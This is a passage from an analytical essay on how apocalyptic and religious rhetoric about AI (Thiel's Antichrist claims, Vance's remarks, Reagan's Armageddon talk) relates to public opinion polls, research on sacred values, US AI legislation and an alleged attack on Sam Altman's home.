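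Luck may have mattered as much as any of this. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade" in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. True and false claims can both spread this way. A small early advantage, such as a few well-known accounts sharing a post within the hour, can determine whether a story spreads worldwide or reaches few people. There are too few resignations to compare, and they differ in too many ways, for anyone to say which explanation matters most.

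The view count does not show that Coxon changed many minds either. One person can account for several views, so it is a mistake to treat 100 million views as 100 million people, as Lichtenberg does at one point. Many Americans were also already worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, eleven months earlier, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

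In the week after Coxon's posts, Public First asked 2,064 Americans a similar question for Politico. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown: 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The two polls gave respondents different answer choices, so the gap between 53 and 63 percent does not measure Coxon's influence.

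Polls that repeat a question are more useful. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending September 20 thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could be sampling error. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

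Coxon had more obvious success with politicians. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had urged an international treaty on superintelligence. In the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent favoured continuing.

His warning could also produce the false-alarm effect, because it includes a date. He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which wouldn't be proved wrong if everyone survived. Suppose the true chance of extinction within ten years is 10 percent, about the lowest figure that fits Hubinger's estimate. Humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving, and if it did, many people would remember the warning as a false alarm even though the estimate had been right.

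Coxon has tried to be precise. He thinks the word "doom" sounds over the top, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. But International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* notes that the line about extinction was the one that spread.

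## What happens to policy when opponents are cast as agents of evil

Politicians who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can usually still bargain over the rules for it. If one side wants AI companies to report serious accidents within a day and the other would give them a month, they can settle on a week. Bargaining is harder when one side believes the other serves the Antichrist, as Thiel has said of several AI safety advocates.

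The historian Robert Fuller, who wrote a book about Americans' habit of naming the Antichrist, told The New Republic that once people label their adversaries in cosmic terms, "there's going to be no compromise". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, applies the idea to Thiel. If regulators are the Antichrist's legionnaires, he argues, nobody can discuss AI regulation in good faith, and even asking whether a carbon price is well designed becomes spiritually dangerous. Neither cites a negotiation that failed for this reason, but psychologists have studied a similar situation, in which people come to regard a political issue as sacred.

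### Why a better offer can make things worse

Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for any material benefit, whether or not the value is religious. Doubling an offer to buy a couple's child, for example, won't make the parents more likely to accept, because they object to selling the child at any price. If a political issue becomes sacred, adding money to an offer may only make it look more like a bribe.

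In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by describing hypothetical peace deals to Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or the smaller group Islamic Jihad. Every deal included a two-state solution. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. The table gives one of the deals that each group considered.

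| Group | People surveyed | Moral absolutists | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 601 | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | 535 | Roughly 80% | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
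| Students | 719 | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to the compromise alone, a third to the compromise with the added benefit, and a third to the compromise with the symbolic concession. Adding the benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but increased both among the absolutists.

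The symbolic concession worked much better on the absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would react with intense anger and disgust. If 50 percent would otherwise have reacted that way, about 34 percent still would. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. The concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were apparently responding to the other side's sacrifice rather than to any practical advantage.

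The results are striking, but the deals were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by rejecting them. Ginges and colleagues also mention earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, in which people gave up supposedly sacred values fairly easily. Some psychologists had concluded from those experiments that such values were only "pseudosacred".

### Is AI policy sacred to anyone?

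The settlers and refugees were answering questions about their homes after decades of violence. Few Americans have anything like that at stake in a rule about testing AI models, so most may behave more like the students in the earlier experiments.

A technology can still become sacred. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as finding the same backfire effect for Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. In *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010), Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found that only a minority of Iranians saw the nuclear programme this way, but even a minority can make negotiation harder, particularly if it includes people in government.

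*Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada*, which applies Atran's work to environmental campaigners, describes when ordinary values turn sacred. A position must mark people as members of a group, and they must identify strongly with that group and feel that it is under threat. Under these conditions, contrary evidence makes them hold the position more firmly.

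Positions on AI only partly meet these conditions. Liberals worry about extinction more than conservatives do, but Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz are worried too, so a person's view of AI doesn't yet reveal their party. The November 2026 midterms may have made it more revealing. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Gestión's *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico* reports that socialists and centrists in the party now talk about AI in much the same way.

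Politicians and companies also keep making material offers, which would be a poor strategy if their opponents were mostly absolutists. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes President Trump's requirement that data centres pay energy dividends to local communities, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give every American $1,000 and transfer half of the country's AI firms to the public. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to cover the local energy and infrastructure costs of its data centres. Trump's dividends didn't win over most voters, but people mainly objected to electricity bills and noise, and they may simply have thought the offer was too small.

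Researchers could adapt the 2007 experiment to find out how many people are absolutists. They could ask supporters and opponents of an AI safety agency whether any benefit would make them change sides, then offer some a compromise with money attached and others a compromise with a symbolic concession. In the symbolic version, the agency's supporters might declare that they would never accept a world government, or its opponents might publicly acknowledge that AI could kill large numbers of people. If Fuller is right, people who think their opponents serve the Antichrist should find the money insulting. They might also reject the symbolic concession, because Thiel expects the Antichrist to say reassuring things.

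### Reagan and Armageddon

Ronald Reagan's presidency allows a rough test of whether a leader who takes the end times seriously will govern accordingly. Reagan had wondered aloud about Armageddon for years, and in 1980 he told the televangelist Jim Bakker that his generation might see it. In June 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, he wrote in his diary that he believed Armageddon was near. In 1983 he told a pro-Israel lobbyist that he looked at the signs in the Old Testament prophets and wondered whether people then living would see them fulfilled.

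Reagan's views on Armageddon had become a campaign issue by the 1984 election, in which he won 49 states. Many readers of Hal Lindsey expected the final war to be nuclear, and critics worried that a president who thought such a war was God's plan would not try very hard to prevent it. In October a group of Christian and Jewish leaders publicly raised the same concern. When the journalist Marvin Kalb asked about it in a televised debate on October 21, Reagan said he had discussed the subject only philosophically. He added that no one knew whether Armageddon was "a thousand years away or day after tomorrow", and that he had never said "we must plan according to Armageddon".

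Reagan also called his opponents evil, telling the National Association of Evangelicals in March 1983 that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". He used the phrase to urge the audience not to support a nuclear freeze that treated both sides as equally at fault. Fuller's account fits this part of Reagan's record quite well, and he signed no arms-control treaty with the Soviets in his first term.

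On December 8, 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Some American Christians thought Gorbachev was the Antichrist, and some conservatives accused Reagan of giving in, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. In Moscow the following spring, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another time.

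Reagan's remarks about prophecy were a poor guide to his policy. One reason is that the prophecy has no timetable, so he could believe it and still negotiate as if the world would go on. His sense that Armageddon might be close may even have made him more afraid of nuclear weapons, since he also said repeatedly that a nuclear war could never be won. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was also a more willing partner than his predecessors.

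Missile defence came close to blocking the bargain. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not limit his missile-defence programme to the laboratory. He may have regarded the programme as almost sacred, though it had nothing to do with scripture. Negotiators can sometimes leave out an issue on which one side won't compromise. The next year, Gorbachev stopped making the missile treaty depend on limits to the programme, and the two leaders then reached agreement.

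Reagan's example refutes the assumption that beliefs about the end times determine policy, though a single president can't show that they never affect it. It suggests paying more attention to what a politician proposes to do than to what he thinks Revelation means.

### Vance on the Antichrist

Vice President JD Vance has come closer than any other senior American official to bringing the Antichrist into public discussion of AI. In a podcast interview released in early September 2026, the Christian host Bryce Crawford asked him about the end times. The Irish Times' *JD Vance says he is doing ‘God’s work’* (2026) quotes him as saying that they are coming, in "thousands of years" or "a few months". Reagan gave Kalb almost the same answer. Vance added that thinking about the end times too much can be very bad.

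Vance said that some things about the world would leave him "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, reports that he then mentioned AI companies and a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model that made him very uncomfortable. He also disliked an acquaintance's use of AI as a marriage counsellor. News reports differ on who called that use "kind of satanic". Lotz and The Irish Times attribute the phrase to Vance. In *Vance talks about the end times and the attempted assassination of Trump* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, Crawford says it and Vance replies "Yeah", then criticises separating people from the social life for which God made them.

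Whoever said it, Vance was talking about AI companies and how people use their products, while Thiel targets regulators, treaties and people who warn about the technology. On this point, Vance sounds more like Joe Allen or Rod Dreher than Thiel.

The Daily Beast's *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'* nevertheless claims that Thiel's obsession has "seemingly dribbled down to Vance". The two men have strong personal ties. Walters notes that Vance worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, before Thiel backed his political career. In his memoir *Communion*, published in June 2026, Vance partly credits Thiel with his conversion. According to Letters from Leo's *The Strange Religion of Peter Thiel*, Vance associated religion with stupidity when he heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011, and was surprised that such a clever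 man was openly Christian.

But Vance told Crawford that the end times had been more of an obsession in his youth, in the late 1990s, when many people were excited about the coming millennium. That was more than ten years before he heard Thiel speak. Thiel may have revived the interest, but The Daily Beast's only evidence is that both men talk about the Antichrist.

Vance also agrees with Thiel about policy. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could hold AI back. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that two weeks after the Crawford interview, he said Americans "should not be scared" and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". The Trojan horse claim is close to Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers and doesn't depend on theology. When Vance mentioned the Antichrist, his examples were reasons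 to distrust AI companies, which if anything would support regulating them more.

### The advisers, Congress and the midterms

Two of the officials most involved in Trump's AI policy also have ties to Thiel. David Sacks, whom Trump chose to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency, worked with Thiel at PayPal and wrote a book with him in the 1990s. Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025, had been Thiel's chief of staff.

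Sacks and Kratsios have both argued against AI regulation in secular terms. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would suit it. A few weeks earlier, Kratsios had told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This was a clear rejection of the kind of world authority Thiel opposes, but Kratsios based it on national sovereignty and did not mention the Antichrist.

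Members of Congress who want restrictions have also used mostly secular arguments. The day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called the industry "out of control" and proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Sanders wants a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops it. According to Gestión, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has asked for forceful regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, came closer to a religious argument in 2025, when he told a conference of conservatives that Americanism and the transhumanist revolution could not coexist. He was attacking technologists and their vision of humanity, which again is the opposite of what Thiel does.

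Two politicians from opposing parties invoked Genesis within days of each other. On December 1 Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that "God gave dominion over this earth to man. Not a machine." The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports that he wanted Congress to protect free speech from AI, and predicted that otherwise the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. He also said that superintelligence would be "just fine" if people stayed in control of it. The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) then reported that Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, thinks many people dislike AI because it represents a loss of control, when God gave dominion to humanity, not robots.

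These arguments are religious, but they are about the world's creation rather than its end. Dominion is a duty or a right that people have at all times, so believing in it does not imply a final deadline or an enemy of God. A believer in human dominion could support safety tests, a free-speech law or a complete ban on superintelligence, and could negotiate over any of them.

None of these officials has called supporters of AI regulation servants of the Antichrist. A member of Congress or a state legislator may have done so, since legislators make far more speeches than reporters cover. But the people with the most influence over federal AI policy have had many chances to use Thiel's accusation and have made their case without it. Gestión's columnist did use it after the midterms, as a joke, writing that Thiel's Antichrist had returned disguised as the Democratic Party.

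Politicians may hear more about the end times from churchgoers than from Thiel. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who started from Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". His congregation of about 150 had been asking him about AI, which he says makes them more anxious than wars or the economy. The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. If beliefs like Hutchinson's reach lawmakers, they seem more likely to lead to restrictions on AI than to prevent them.

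### What lawmakers argued

Lawmakers passed the main American AI measures of 2025 for practical and mostly familiar reasons.

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. Officials said they wanted to protect patients from unqualified products that might give harmful advice, and to protect qualified therapists' jobs. Vance and Crawford discussed a similar practice as satanic, but Illinois treated AI therapy as a matter of professional licensing.

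California's SB 53 deals with catastrophe directly but defines catastrophic risk by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law grew out of a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. They recommended "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Reagan often quoted to Gorbachev, including when they signed the missile treaty. Newsom said the law would protect the public while letting the industry grow. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, she presented it as building on California's law while the federal government lagged behind.

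Congress passed the Take It Down Act in the spring of 2025, after teenage girls described what had happened when classmates made fake nude pictures of them. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Bannon had fought the proposed ban on state AI rules, and religious hostility to AI may have had some influence when the Senate rejected it in July. But Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose opposition helped defeat the ban, argued that the ban would let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. In December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in a race with China.

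None of these laws can be shown to have depended on religious framing. Some lawmakers may have had unstated religious motives, but their public reasons are enough to explain the votes, and the same reasons persuaded colleagues who didn't share their faith.

In September 2026, Trump rejected guardrails for AI more completely than Vance had. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later, he hosted the heads of leading AI companies, who promised to police themselves. A politician can evidently refuse to negotiate over safety rules without believing that anyone is possessed. Trump's position should also worry Thiel more than an ordinary testing law does, because it makes everyone's safety depend on the character of one powerful ruler. Thiel has said that an American president might turn out to be either the katechon or the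 Antichrist.

### The attack on Altman's home

Thiel's critics fear what might happen to people who are called servants of evil. Critics of AI safety advocates similarly fear that someone who is certain AI will kill everyone may decide that violence against its makers is justified.

The Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home in April 2026 injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old with no criminal record, outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to kill everyone inside. By May, prosecutors had charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. The charges and any account of his motive are allegations.

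His earlier statements are better documented. Religion News Service reports that in a podcast interview recorded in January, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. He had also mused about violence against technology leaders in a chat on an anti-AI server. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, goes further, saying that his beliefs led him to carry out the attack and that he had a manifesto listing AI executives to kill. She treats his guilt and motive as established but cites no court finding.

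After the attack, Yudkowsky partly blamed accelerationists, who want to develop AI quickly and without regulation. They in turn accused people like him of radicalising the young, and Andreessen said that people like Yudkowsky were morally and legally responsible.

The legal half of Andreessen's accusation is weak. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A book that asks governments for a treaty falls far short of that standard. The moral half is harder to dismiss. Moreno-Gama's interview is evidence that Yudkowsky influenced his beliefs about AI, but not that Yudkowsky influenced him to attack anyone. Yudkowsky's accusation has a similar fault, because accelerationists were also arguing for a lawful policy.

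Even someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone can justify an attack only if they also believe that the attack would make extinction less likely and that no lawful action would work as well. Yudkowsky disputes both beliefs when he says that "only law can prevent extinction". If Altman died, OpenAI would presumably appoint someone else, its competitors would carry on, and the public would have a reason to despise people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky does think governments should be prepared to bomb a rogue data centre, but he wants them to do so to enforce an international agreement, which does not give individuals permission to attack.

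That reasoning may not persuade the people who most need to hear it. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence under existential threat had more to do with justice and meaning than with practical benefit. It suggests that people who think their survival is at stake may stop weighing costs and see a battle of good against evil, even if they have little chance of success. The participants were thinking about conflict with Palestinians and Iran, so the result may not apply to AI. If it does, showing that an attack would be useless might not deter someone who wants to punish people they consider guilty.

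Such people are rare. Ginges and Atran note that sacred causes usually move only a small part of a population to violence. Judging by the Politico poll, well over 100 million American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so fear of AI is a very poor way to identify dangerous people. Abrams cites only a few cases. Besides the attack on Altman's home, she discusses the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader had been on the fringe of the rationalist community, and the older case of Theodore Kaczynski, who spent nearly twenty years bombing people he associated with modern technology.

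Abrams recommends that AI leaders be open about the risks of their products but avoid "doomerism", and that public discussion rely on facts rather than fear. She supports this partly with research by Billet's team linking end-times beliefs to acceptance of extreme action, but the team did not ask about attacks on individuals.

Her advice is also hard to follow when the facts themselves are frightening. If Evan Hubinger believes the estimate he gave after Coxon resigned, he can't make it sound calm without misleading people. But he can explain what people can lawfully do about the danger and avoid calling particular executives murderers.

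The same advice applies to Thiel, whose lectures Abrams includes among the apocalyptic stories that industry leaders have spread. Thiel names living people, including Thunberg and Yudkowsky, and a listener who believes him will think they are helping the worst enemy humanity will ever have. Fuller told The New Republic that this kind of thinking can lead people to justify immoral acts, because they feel they must do whatever is necessary to defeat a satanic enemy. He was describing a pattern in American history, not an attack on anyone Thiel has named. But Thunberg and Yudkowsky have as much reason as Altman to worry about the one listener in a million who takes such language as an instruction.
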